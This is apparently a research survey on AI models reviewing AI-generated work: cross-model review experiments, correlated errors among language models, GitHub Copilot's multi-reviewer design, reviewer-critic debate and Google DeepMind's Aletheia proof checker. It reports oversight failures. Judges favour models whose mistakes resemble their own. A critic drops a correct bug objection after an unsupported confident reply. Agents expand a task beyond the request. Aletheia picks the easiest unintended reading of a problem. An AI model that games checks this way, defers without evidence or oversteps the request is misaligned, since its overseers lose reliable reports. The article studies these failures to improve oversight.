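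| Claude, new session, with the request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Claude had a significantly higher F1 when it reviewed the work in a new session, seeing only the work itself, than when it made a second pass in the original conversation. No other reviewer's F1 differed significantly from that of the new-session review. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation, so using another company's model was not an advantage by itself.

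Two fresh Claude sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude session plus one GPT-5.4 session found 56.7%. This 14-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.006), although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 22 points. Two GPT-5.4 sessions found 52.4%, a figure that covers only 29 pieces because one session failed. On those 29 pieces the mixed pair was only 4.1 points ahead, and the interval, from −2.1 to 10.3, includes zero.

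Claude's first review missed 63% of the errors, so 63% of the errors found by an independent second reviewer would be new, however many it found in total. The actual share was 45% for GPT-5.4 and at most 28% for the second Claude session, which mostly found the same errors as the first.

Repeated runs of the same model can differ a lot, though, so a few errors found by only one model are not evidence that two models tend to catch different errors. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran a small code-review system twice with identical first-round prompts. One run found the planted defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20. To account for this kind of variation, Song also compared the overlap between sessions of one model with the overlap between models. Two sessions of the same model both found 52% to 62% of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap was 46% when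 Claude was paired with GPT-5.4 and 37% when it was paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Part of that drop may only reflect unequal skill. If one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds 30 of those 60, their overlap is 50%, even though the weaker one contributes nothing new. Changing the context made little difference to the overlap. Claude's reviews in the original conversation and in a new one overlapped by 60%, about as much as two reviews from the same context.

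### Code and documents

For code, Claude's fresh sessions had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when given the request. For tutorials the order was reversed, with all six cross-model conditions scoring between 30% and 42% and all four same-model conditions between 17% and 25%. Song suggests that a model understands its own programming patterns better than another model does, while a document benefits from a reader with different expectations. Both explanations are guesses, and the study covered only ten pieces of code and ten tutorials.

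Claude's higher F1 score on code also came from precision. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors (40.0%, compared with 36.7% for Claude), but a larger share of Claude's comments matched a planted error. A team that mainly wants to catch errors could reasonably prefer GPT-5.4 for code, despite its lower F1 score.

### How far to trust the experiment

Claude generated all 30 pieces, so "a different model" always meant a model other than Claude. The texts were all in Korean. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number, keyword and error type, and nobody checked the results by hand. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. Because the program searched for Korean keywords, it may have undercounted the errors Claude found and made the mixed pair's advantage look larger than it was.

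A more serious problem is that the records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, because another Claude session copied the findings into files. Song discarded one run after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining records may be fine, but nobody can verify them.

The results also depend on which runs are paired. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best one. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude runs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Mixed pairs therefore look better than Claude pairs whichever runs are used, but the worst mixed pair found fewer errors than the two GPT-5.4 sessions did.

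Song looked for the same effect in two other datasets. In a test on 12 news articles with 43 errors, Claude found 24 errors over three runs and GPT-5.4 found 33. Together they found 37, close to the 39 expected if their misses were independent. On an older public collection of AI reviews, mainly by models from early 2024, replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus added half a percentage point, well within chance.

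### Do stronger models err more alike?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models on simpler tasks in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well the resume fit the job description in 1,800 pairs.

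For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which two good models will reach however different they are. On Helm, models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

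The company behind a model was a poor predictor of how similar its errors were to another model's. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. In a statistical analysis of the Helm data, sharing a company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points, while predicted agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and accuracy had effects of similar size, and a shared architecture raised agreement by another 8 points.

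The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the chance that a second model will miss an error that the first one missed. It could be high even if the two models rarely failed on the same question. More accurate models may also appear more alike because of errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and appear to share a mistake, and such cases probably make up a larger share of the "errors" of strong models. The researchers also concede that some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models may choose them more often for that reason.

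Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that compares two models' agreement with what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, with four options per question. If they are independent, both will be right 64% of the time, and they will pick the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 of the time, or 1.3%. Expected agreement is the sum, 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the score uses the probability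 each model assigns to each option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets of questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which may mean this training makes models more alike.

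This similarity also affected how models judged each other's work. Nine models graded free-text answers by 39 models without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, not only to its relatives. Kim and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer.

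Both studies found that stronger models make more similar errors, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier on multiple-choice questions, whereas a reviewer has to find errors without a list of options. Two strong reviewers can also still catch more errors together than two weak ones, even if their misses overlap more. If two weak reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, 16% of errors get past both. If two stronger reviewers each miss 20% and share half of those misses, 10% get past both.

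### Similar errors in other tasks

Models share errors in open-ended work too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while the typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) had models label political texts. On one set, pairs of models shared 52% of their errors on average, compared with about 13% expected if their errors were independent.

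*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers by one model with answers by different models on rough numerical estimation. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. With a correlation of r, averaging n estimates reduces error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty estimates from different models are therefore equivalent to only about 1.65 independent estimates, compared with about 1.1 for thirty from one model. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other models did.

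Humans share errors too. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers worked separately from the same specification, but their programs still failed on many of the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Most failures came from a few kinds of bug that recurred in programs that looked different. Combining several programs still improved reliability on average.

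### Errors that every model missed

All eight models missed 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities in the security benchmark SecPRBench. If the models' misses were independent, multiplying their individual miss rates would give the expected number missed by all eight, which is only about 0.05. The three leading models (Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3) together found 238 vulnerabilities, and the other five added just four more.

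Thirteen of the 23 were logic errors, although logic errors made up about a third of the benchmark. Nine were in V8, the JavaScript engine, which supplied 44 of the 265 cases. At least four models reported problems in nearly all of the 23 changes, so several reviewers can object to the same change without any of them identifying its known fault. Yang and colleagues list several possible reasons for the excess of joint misses, including difficulty, shared training data, overly strict criteria and mistakes by the AI judge, but they can't tell from their data which of these explain it.

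Some of the faults could be found without a new model. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight models, found six of them when it ran in Anthropic's security harness, though its reports were much longer. Three of the six involved the timing of simultaneous operations.

In Litvak's test on psychology papers, every system missed the same seven of 100 errors, far more than would be expected if their misses were independent. All seven were omissions. One paper had lost its statement about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and its assurance that the researchers had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported the best one. No system flagged the omission. Litvak points to an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models had trouble identifying what was missing from a document even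 when they could compare it with the original.

The other 93 errors are good evidence for using different models. The best single system caught 71, and all the general-purpose models together caught 91. Running the same model three times caught nothing extra. But the eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Many were probably duplicates, but someone would still have to sort them.

Song's planted errors fit the same pattern. GPT-5.4, the stronger outside model, found 58% of the factual errors, while fresh Claude sessions found 48%. GPT-5.4 had little advantage on missing functionality, where the figures were only 21% and 19%.

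*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested reviewers on 110 short programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Six sets of reviewers read the programs a total of forty times and never flagged 32 of them. Two AI raters judged that for 25 of these 32, the written request did not settle which result the hidden tests expected. For example, a request for the two largest numbers in a list may not say in which order to return them. A reviewer can't be expected to know the order, but it could point out the ambiguity. The raters classified 68 of the 110 programs this way, and at least one reading still flagged 43 of those.

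*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) also found that all the models it tested missed some of the same kinds of errors. They missed cases where a program exposed internal data, because nothing in the code indicated which fields were confidential. They also missed errors in business rules and flaws that let someone exhaust a system's resources. The researchers partly blame their own prompts, which emphasized access permissions.

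To catch most of these faults, the reviewer must compare the work with something it can't see, such as a deleted sentence, an unstated rule or a company's policy on confidential data. Another model with the same files and instructions will often have the same problem. Giving the first reviewer the missing policy or a list of what a complete paper should contain would probably be cheaper than adding a second model. Missing information doesn't explain every case, since ten of the 23 vulnerabilities were not logic errors and a harness found six from the code alone.

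### A different model or a better one?

The three pairs in Song's experiment allow a rough answer. Replacing one of the two Claude reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised recall by 14 points, while replacing both raised it by about 10. Someone who can use either model would therefore gain about 4 points from mixing them rather than using GPT-5.4 for both reviews, if mixing helps at all.

This calculation credits the better model with much of the gain, even though the mixed pair contained only one GPT-5.4 review. If replacing both reviews is worth 10 points, replacing one should be worth about 5, which leaves 9 points for using two different models. By these two methods, the better model accounts for between a third and three quarters of the gain. The true share may be higher, since the mixed pair included Claude's luckiest run.

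Comparisons between reviewers from different companies can mislead if one model objects more readily than another. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, GPT-5.6 terra blocked 30.0% of Claude Haiku's faulty programs in at least one of eight readings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 3.6%. But GPT-5.6 terra also blocked more of the correct programs, 16.0% compared with Sonnet's 3.3%. When the researchers counted any objection, however minor, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.6 terra flagged 34.5% and 19.3%. Which model caught more faulty programs depended on how severe an objection had to be to count, so these results don't establish that either was better at finding faults.

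Other experiments confirm that it matters both how skilled the reviewer is and whether it is a different model from the generator. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked one another's solutions to hard math problems. All three found Claude's errors the easiest to identify. Claude was the weakest reviewer and could not identify errors in the stronger models' work, even though it came from a different company. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each generator's errors were, every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers. A different model of equal skill should therefore have some advantage as a reviewer.

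A much weaker model probably won't catch many errors that the stronger one misses. On SecPRBench, GPT-5.6 sol would have added only four vulnerabilities to the 202 that GPT-6 sol found, though both models come from the same company. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, Codex made Claude's programs worse on balance. When two models have similar ability and the budget allows two reviews, getting one review from each is sensible. If one model is clearly better, there is little evidence that replacing one of its reviews with one from the weaker model would help.

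## Do more reviewers, more rounds or a critic of the reviewer help?

A second review often finds errors that the first one missed, but each extra review also brings more false alarms, which someone has to sort through. Instead of adding more reviews, a team could pay for a second round, in which a reviewer looks at the work again after the first review, or for a critic that checks the review before the generator acts on it.

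### Several reviewers at once

GitHub has rebuilt Copilot's code review around groups of reviewers that work separately. 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, a Korean news report, explains GitHub's reasoning. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a particular bug. If n such reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is:

1 − (1 − 0.6)^n

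This gives 84% for two reviewers and 94% for three. The cost doubles or triples, but the wait grows only slightly because the reviewers run at the same time.

The formula is right for a single bug but too optimistic when applied to a reviewer's average recall. Suppose a reviewer always finds half of the bugs and has a 20% chance of finding each of the others. Its average recall is also 60%, but two runs would find only 68% of the bugs and three runs 74%. According to 송, GitHub's gains from rerunning the same reviewer shrank after the third run, because each model has some bugs it rarely catches however often it runs.

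GitHub therefore tried mixing models from different companies. Pogorelec reports that the best mixture of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2% of the critical bugs on ReviewBench, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup. Both had a budget of $3 per review, so the gain can't come from a larger budget.

Some of the gain may come from luck, though. GitHub counts single-model setups among the possible mixtures, so the best mixture can never score lower than the best single model. Trying more setups on the same 219 changes also gives more chances for one to score well by accident, so the gain could be smaller on new code.

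The percentages come from news coverage of GitHub's tests, but GitHub's release notes confirm the change in design. In September, GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced a group of agents for Lite, the cheapest level of review. On November 6, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) added that Balanced, the middle level, now used three reviewer models and another model to combine their findings. According to 송, however, all three Balanced reviewers run GPT-6.1 Sol, so the 66.2% doesn't describe Balanced.

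### Merging the findings

GitHub merges the reviewers' findings in two ways. In Lite, Copilot posts a comment only if enough reviewers reported the same problem. In Balanced and the new top level, Max, a separate critic agent checks the findings and can open files outside the proposed change.

송 describes an example from GitHub that shows how the two methods can differ. Three reviewers read a change to a program that caches product data, which means storing it temporarily for quick access.

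| Finding | Reviewers who reported it | Real bug? |
|---|---|---|
| The code gives an expiry time in seconds, but the cache expects milliseconds | 3 | Yes |
| The cache keeps old data after a product's name changes | 2 | Yes |
| The program crashes if a product is missing | 1 | No |

If one vote is enough, Copilot posts all three findings, and precision is 67%. Requiring two votes removes only the false alarm. Requiring three also removes a real bug, so recall falls to 50%. The best threshold varies from one change to the next, and nobody knows it in advance. The checking agent could avoid this problem by opening another file and seeing that the code there already handled missing products.

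Voting also partly defeats the purpose of adding reviewers, which is to catch bugs that the others miss, because a bug that only one reviewer notices gets only one vote.

The table combines details from Pogorelec and 송. The share of issues caught is GitHub's estimate, and the costs and times are medians.

| Level | Reviewers | Merging | Issues caught | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, all GPT-5.6 Luna | Vote | 57% | $0.19 | 4 min |
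| Balanced | Three, all GPT-6.1 Sol | Checking agent (GPT-6 Astra) | 61% | $1.18 | 4 min |
| Max | Eight, across three models | Checking agent | 67% | $7.90 | 12 min |

Max cost almost seven times as much as Balanced and caught six points more. That difference is uncertain, because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, and the other two levels on 1.4 million pull requests that included outside projects. GitHub says the checking agent produced better findings than voting in its experiments. Readers can't confirm this from the table, because Lite and Balanced also use different models.

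### A second round

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a second round of review helps, using the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors as the later comparison of Claude with GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6 played every role. In two versions, the first reviewer wrote follow-up questions after its review, and a new session reviewed the piece again. In one of these, the new session received only the questions with the piece. In the other, it also received answers from another session, which played the author but had not seen the original conversation. In a third version, the second reviewer saw only the piece, and Song pooled the findings of both reviews.

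| Review | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | Duplicates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 3.0 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.0 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Two separate reviews, pooled | 3.1 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

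The second round with questions and answers increased recall by about eight points and false alarms by 62%, or roughly eight more false alarms for each additional planted error found. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, finding one more error takes well over an hour of checking. This might be worthwhile for a security hole, but not for a minor mistake in a tutorial.

The table shows a gain in recall, although Song describes this study in *When Does a Second Model Help?* as finding more false alarms and no improvement in recall. The gain depends on the rule for matching findings to planted errors. When Song used the loosest rule, one round had higher recall than two rounds with questions and answers.

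Song's explanation is that a second-round reviewer is under pressure to report something new after it can find no more errors. On one piece of code, the first round found three planted errors. The second produced seven new findings, only one of which was a planted error. The others included style suggestions and speculation about performance.

Pressure to find something new can't explain why two separate reviews produced the most false alarms, because the second reviewer didn't know about the first review. The more likely cause is that Song kept every finding from both reviews. Song also counted duplicates against precision. If a program merged them, the gap would narrow, with precision at about 34% for one review and 24% for two.

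Song also tried three separate reviews and kept only findings that at least two of them reported. This gave an F1 of 39.3%, the highest in the study, but a single review scored 37.6%, so voting across three reviews added less than two points. The results for pooling and voting suggest that how a system merges reviews can matter more than their number.

Giving the second reviewer the questions and answers also distracted it. Its original instructions were to check whether the author's answers were correct, and in one trial, three of its four new findings were about the answers rather than the work. Song then told the reviewer to use the answers just for reference, but false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

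A pilot on ten pieces suggests that a third round makes the review worse. F1 was 36.6% after one round, 27.0% after two rounds with questions and answers, and 21.6% after three. Recall rose only slightly, from 48% to 52% and then 54%.

The study covers only one model and planted errors, and some of the extra false alarms in the second round may be real errors that Song had not planted. The same kind of single review had a recall of only 27% in Song's comparison of different models. Song attributes the higher scores here to a more lenient matching program, so the ranking of the versions is more trustworthy than the percentages.

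### A critic that argues with the reviewer

GitHub's checking agent has the last word on the reviewers' findings. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, let the reviewer answer back. Their method uses three agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The generator writes a program or a plan.
2. The reviewer examines it and writes a review.
3. A critic, in a fresh session, reads both the work and the review, and agrees or objects.
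4. The reviewer responds and can revise its review. The exchange continues until the two agree, for at most five rounds.
5. The generator edits the work, and a new review begins. The process ends when the reviewer and critic agree immediately that the work has no faults.

The work does not change during steps 2 to 4, so the generator can't act on an objection that the critic is about to refute, and both agents discuss the same version.

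Qiu and Gill compared this method with five simpler or larger ones on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them labeled hard. In self-review, the generator criticized and revised its own program. With one or two reviewers, it revised the program once in response to their comments. The largest panel, called MARS, had three reviewers that separately accepted or rejected the program, and another agent that read their reviews and made the decision. The generator revised rejected programs for up to two rounds.

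| Method | Agents | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

(One passage in the paper gives 85% for MARS, but the five-point gain it states in the same sentence fits the 82% in its table.)

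With 105 problems, one percentage point is about one problem. The drop with two reviewers is two problems, which means very little. The method with a critic solved five more problems than MARS and ten more than the generator without review.

The methods were tested on the same problems, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many problems the method with a critic solved that MARS didn't, and vice versa. The evidence is strongest if the method with a critic solved everything MARS solved, plus five more. Even then, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the methods were equally good. The evidence is weaker if MARS solved some problems that the other method missed. The ten-problem lead over no review is more convincing. It would be statistically significant if the method with a critic failed on no more than five of the problems that the generator solved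 without review.

It is less clear that the critic caused the improvement. With one or two reviewers, the generator could edit its program only once, but with a critic it could keep editing until both agents approved. The extra revisions may account for some of the improvement. Testing a version with repeated edits but no critic would have shown how much.

### When the critic gives in

A critic can also make a review worse. Qiu and Gill tested this on 100 pull requests from *SWE-PRBench*, which scores reviews against human reviewers' comments, and used GPT-5.2 to match the comments. Kumar (2026) built the benchmark from 350 pull requests and found that eight models, shown only the changed lines, caught just 15% to 31% of the issues people had raised. Qiu and Gill's scores aren't comparable with Kumar's, because Kumar's best model, with a recall of 31%, could reach an F1 of only 47% even with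 perfect precision.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, first version | 45.7% |
| One reviewer | 49.5% |
| MARS | 50.1% |
| Two reviewers | 50.3% |
| Reviewer and critic, evidence required | 53.3% |

The first version scored lower than a single reviewer. In one case that Qiu and Gill examined, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic raised a concern about a bug, which the researchers later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument about the file as a whole and cited no code. The critic then changed its verdict to agreement, so the final review left out the bug. MARS caught the same bug. Its reviewers don't talk to each other, so none of them could persuade another to drop a correct objection.

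Qiu and Gill call this agreement without enough evidence "false consensus". It is especially misleading because a developer who sees only the final review might think that two agents had independently approved the code, when one of them had found the bug and then withdrawn its objection. Users of such a system should therefore record withdrawn objections as well as the final verdict.

The agents can also agree on too many objections. In another case, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic accepted all of them and added one of its own. A formatting step then turned each objection into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five as fabricated.

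To fix these problems, the researchers changed only the instructions. The critic now had to choose between three responses:

- It could agree, in which case the reviewer kept its findings.
- It could cite code that contradicted a finding, in which case the reviewer had to revise the finding.
- It could raise a concern without such evidence. The reviewer then had to cite code that confirmed the bug, and keep it, or code that refuted the bug, and drop it.

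Under the third rule, the reviewer in the first case would have had to point to code that showed there was no bug, and could not have dismissed the critic's concern with a general argument about the file. Citing code gives the critic or a human something specific to check, although the reviewer can still misunderstand the line it cites and reach the wrong answer.

With the new rules, F1 rose from 45.7% to 53.3%. Qiu and Gill wrote them after studying failures on this benchmark, then tested them on the same 100 pull requests. They did not revise the competing methods in this way. The three-point lead over two reviewers could therefore shrink or vanish on other code. The comparison with the first version is more informative because it used the same agents in the same roles and changed only the rules for disagreement.

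The rules may also work badly for some faults. The reviewer had to cite evidence from the changed lines, but a missing security check may leave no evidence there. The evidence might be in another file or in a policy that the agents can't see. A designer could add another outcome for concerns that neither agent can settle, and send those concerns to a human.

### Repairing real bugs

Qiu and Gill also tested a critic on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which include feature requests as well as bugs. The generator was Claude Code, which read a description of the method and decided when to call the reviewer and critic. With the critic, it solved 75.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.6% using MARS and 71.6% on its own. Adding the reviewer and critic used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as Claude Code alone.

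The gain over Claude Code alone is 18 tasks. A net gain of 18 would be very unlikely to be due to chance if the two versions had different outcomes on only 30 tasks, but it could well be if they differed on 100. Using the extra tokens for more attempts might also have produced some of the gain.

In one successful case, a plotting library lost the user's label settings whenever a program cleared a chart. Claude Code alone and MARS wrote patches of 45 and 50 lines that restored the settings afterwards, and both failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in the other method at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The generator then wrote a patch of about 20 lines that changed the function deleting the settings, and it passed.

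In another case, discussion led the agents to fail a simple task, which was to let users add header rows when writing a table in a certain format. Claude Code alone did this in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the version with a critic, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the separate function for reading tables, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The generator added a new reading function, removed an existing setting, and failed the tests.

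Asking for evidence might not have prevented this, because the reviewer's question was reasonable and the feature was in fact missing. The critic needed to check whether the user had requested it. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a scope check, and calling the reviewer and critic only when the generator is uncertain or the change affects high-risk code. The second suggestion would save money on easy tasks, but the generator's confident errors outside high-risk code would go unreviewed.

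## When do reviewers approve flawed work?

A false alarm wastes time but gets the work looked at again, whereas after a false approval the next person usually assumes the work is sound. Sometimes a reviewer approves flawed work because it overlooks a fault it had everything it needed to find. The documented cases also point to four other causes, which a more capable reviewer might not avoid.

| Cause | What happens | Example |
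|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The reviewer can't see the files that would expose the fault | A paper describes an experiment that nobody ran |
| Wrong question | The work passes a check that doesn't cover what the user wanted | A valid proof answers an easier question than the intended one |
| Deference | The reviewer takes the author's word for something | A critic drops a correct objection after a confident reply |
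| Diffused responsibility | Each agent checks one part and nobody checks the whole | A team's finished program misses patients who need treatment |

### Proofs that passed Aletheia's reviewer

Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics, Aletheia, has a generator that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a reviewer (called the "verifier") that looks for flaws, and a third agent that makes repairs (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). The cycle repeats until the reviewer approves a proof or the attempts run out. The researchers made review a separate step because the model could find flaws in a finished proof that it had missed while writing it. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

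Aletheia can also report that it found no solution, which Google DeepMind (2026) says made researchers more efficient. How much time this saves depends on how many of the approved answers are right. In December 2025, the company ran Aletheia on 700 problems that were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. Its reviewer approved answers to 212 of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how mathematicians graded the 200 answers that they could clearly call right or wrong.

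| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the approved proofs were wrong. On problems this hard, most drafts are probably wrong, so even a strict reviewer will approve more wrong proofs than right ones. The share of wrong proofs that the reviewer approves may therefore be lower than two thirds.

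Repeated attempts raise the chance that a reviewer approves flawed work. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of flawed drafts, and the generator may submit up to ten drafts for each problem. If all ten are flawed and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. These numbers are invented, since the study doesn't report how many drafts Aletheia wrote. A process that stops at the first approval also tends to select drafts with errors the reviewer can't detect.

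Aletheia's approvals were much more reliable on easier problems. On 30 olympiad-level problems, it returned 29 solutions, which scored 96%. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. These tests used a stronger Gemini model than the Erdős study, so problem difficulty explains only part of the difference.

The human grades are also imperfect. Most of the mathematicians who did the first round of grading were not specialists in the problem's field, and they worked quickly to narrow the pool. Careful graders also disagreed about Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four of five mathematicians accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because it justified an important step only by citing "standard" theorems. They never reached agreement, and the paper prints a solution from another run.

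In February 2026, two newer versions of Aletheia attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had already solved but not published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) added another review by Gemini 3 Deep Think, which rejected one answer and left 12, six from each version. Experts accepted nine of the 12, although two of the seven experts consulted on one of those nine considered it incomplete.

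One of the three rejected answers relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. The rule holds only under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof had not established. The additional reviewer had called the proof fixable and revised it without closing this gap. Its instructions included checking for unstated assumptions, so it probably just overlooked this one.

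Experts rejected 25% of the approved FirstProof answers, including one that misread the question. The share in the Erdős study was 93.5% if answers to unintended questions are also counted as rejected. Both the models and the system around them had improved by the time of FirstProof. But every FirstProof question was known to have an answer within reach of current mathematics, while some of the Erdős problems may not have one, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

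### Correct answers to the wrong question

The 50 answers to unintended questions contained valid proofs, so a reviewer that checked only the reasoning would have found no errors. Most of the misunderstandings came from definitions, because some technical terms have several accepted meanings and Aletheia had not received the list of conventions on the database's website. Using the wrong meaning often made a hard problem trivial.

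Feng and colleagues observe that Aletheia tends to choose whichever reading of a problem is easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that it isn't the intended one. Such a reading leads to a short, valid proof, which a reviewer is likely to approve. On FirstProof, one version of Aletheia also misread a problem by using an outdated meaning of a technical term. The additional reviewer marked the answer correct, but the human experts classified it as a misinterpretation and did not check the mathematics further.

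Sometimes the written question is wrong. Problem 75 asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists. The website copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, which mistakenly left out a condition on the size of the network. Aletheia solved the problem as written, and the researchers learned of the mistake only when they consulted outside experts. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed one of the other papers in which Erdős stated the problem correctly, because the website and the 1995 paper contained the same error.

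A proof can also answer the intended question without adding anything new. Of the 13 fully successful answers, nine were to problems already solved in the literature. As many as nine answers once seemed new, but that number fell to four as people found older solutions. (The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports five new and eight old, based on an earlier version of the study.) The researchers spent longer searching the literature and working out what each problem meant than checking the proofs.

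### What formal proof has changed

A computer can now do much of the checking that Aletheia's reviewer did badly. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written as code. If the Erdős study had required a Lean proof for each answer, the 137 flawed ones would have failed. The 50 valid answers to unintended questions could still have passed, because Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given, not whether that statement matches the intended question.

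In early 2026, Feng and colleagues considered Lean too restrictive for much of this work, because mathematicians had translated only a tiny part of the research literature into it. Agents have since formalized some very difficult proofs. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in August 2026 a Claude model proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The previous proven bound was about 42%, and the new proof now has a Lean version. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Formalization is also spreading to less famous results. *From Solvers to Research* describes LeanMarathon, a system that formalized seven theorems related to four Erdős problems and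 left no gaps.

As with a Dafny specification, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira list this comparison as part of the human review of the Navier–Stokes result. They also point out that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the case with no outside force, which the theorem doesn't cover. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted a Navier–Stokes proof could easily believe that it covered this case.

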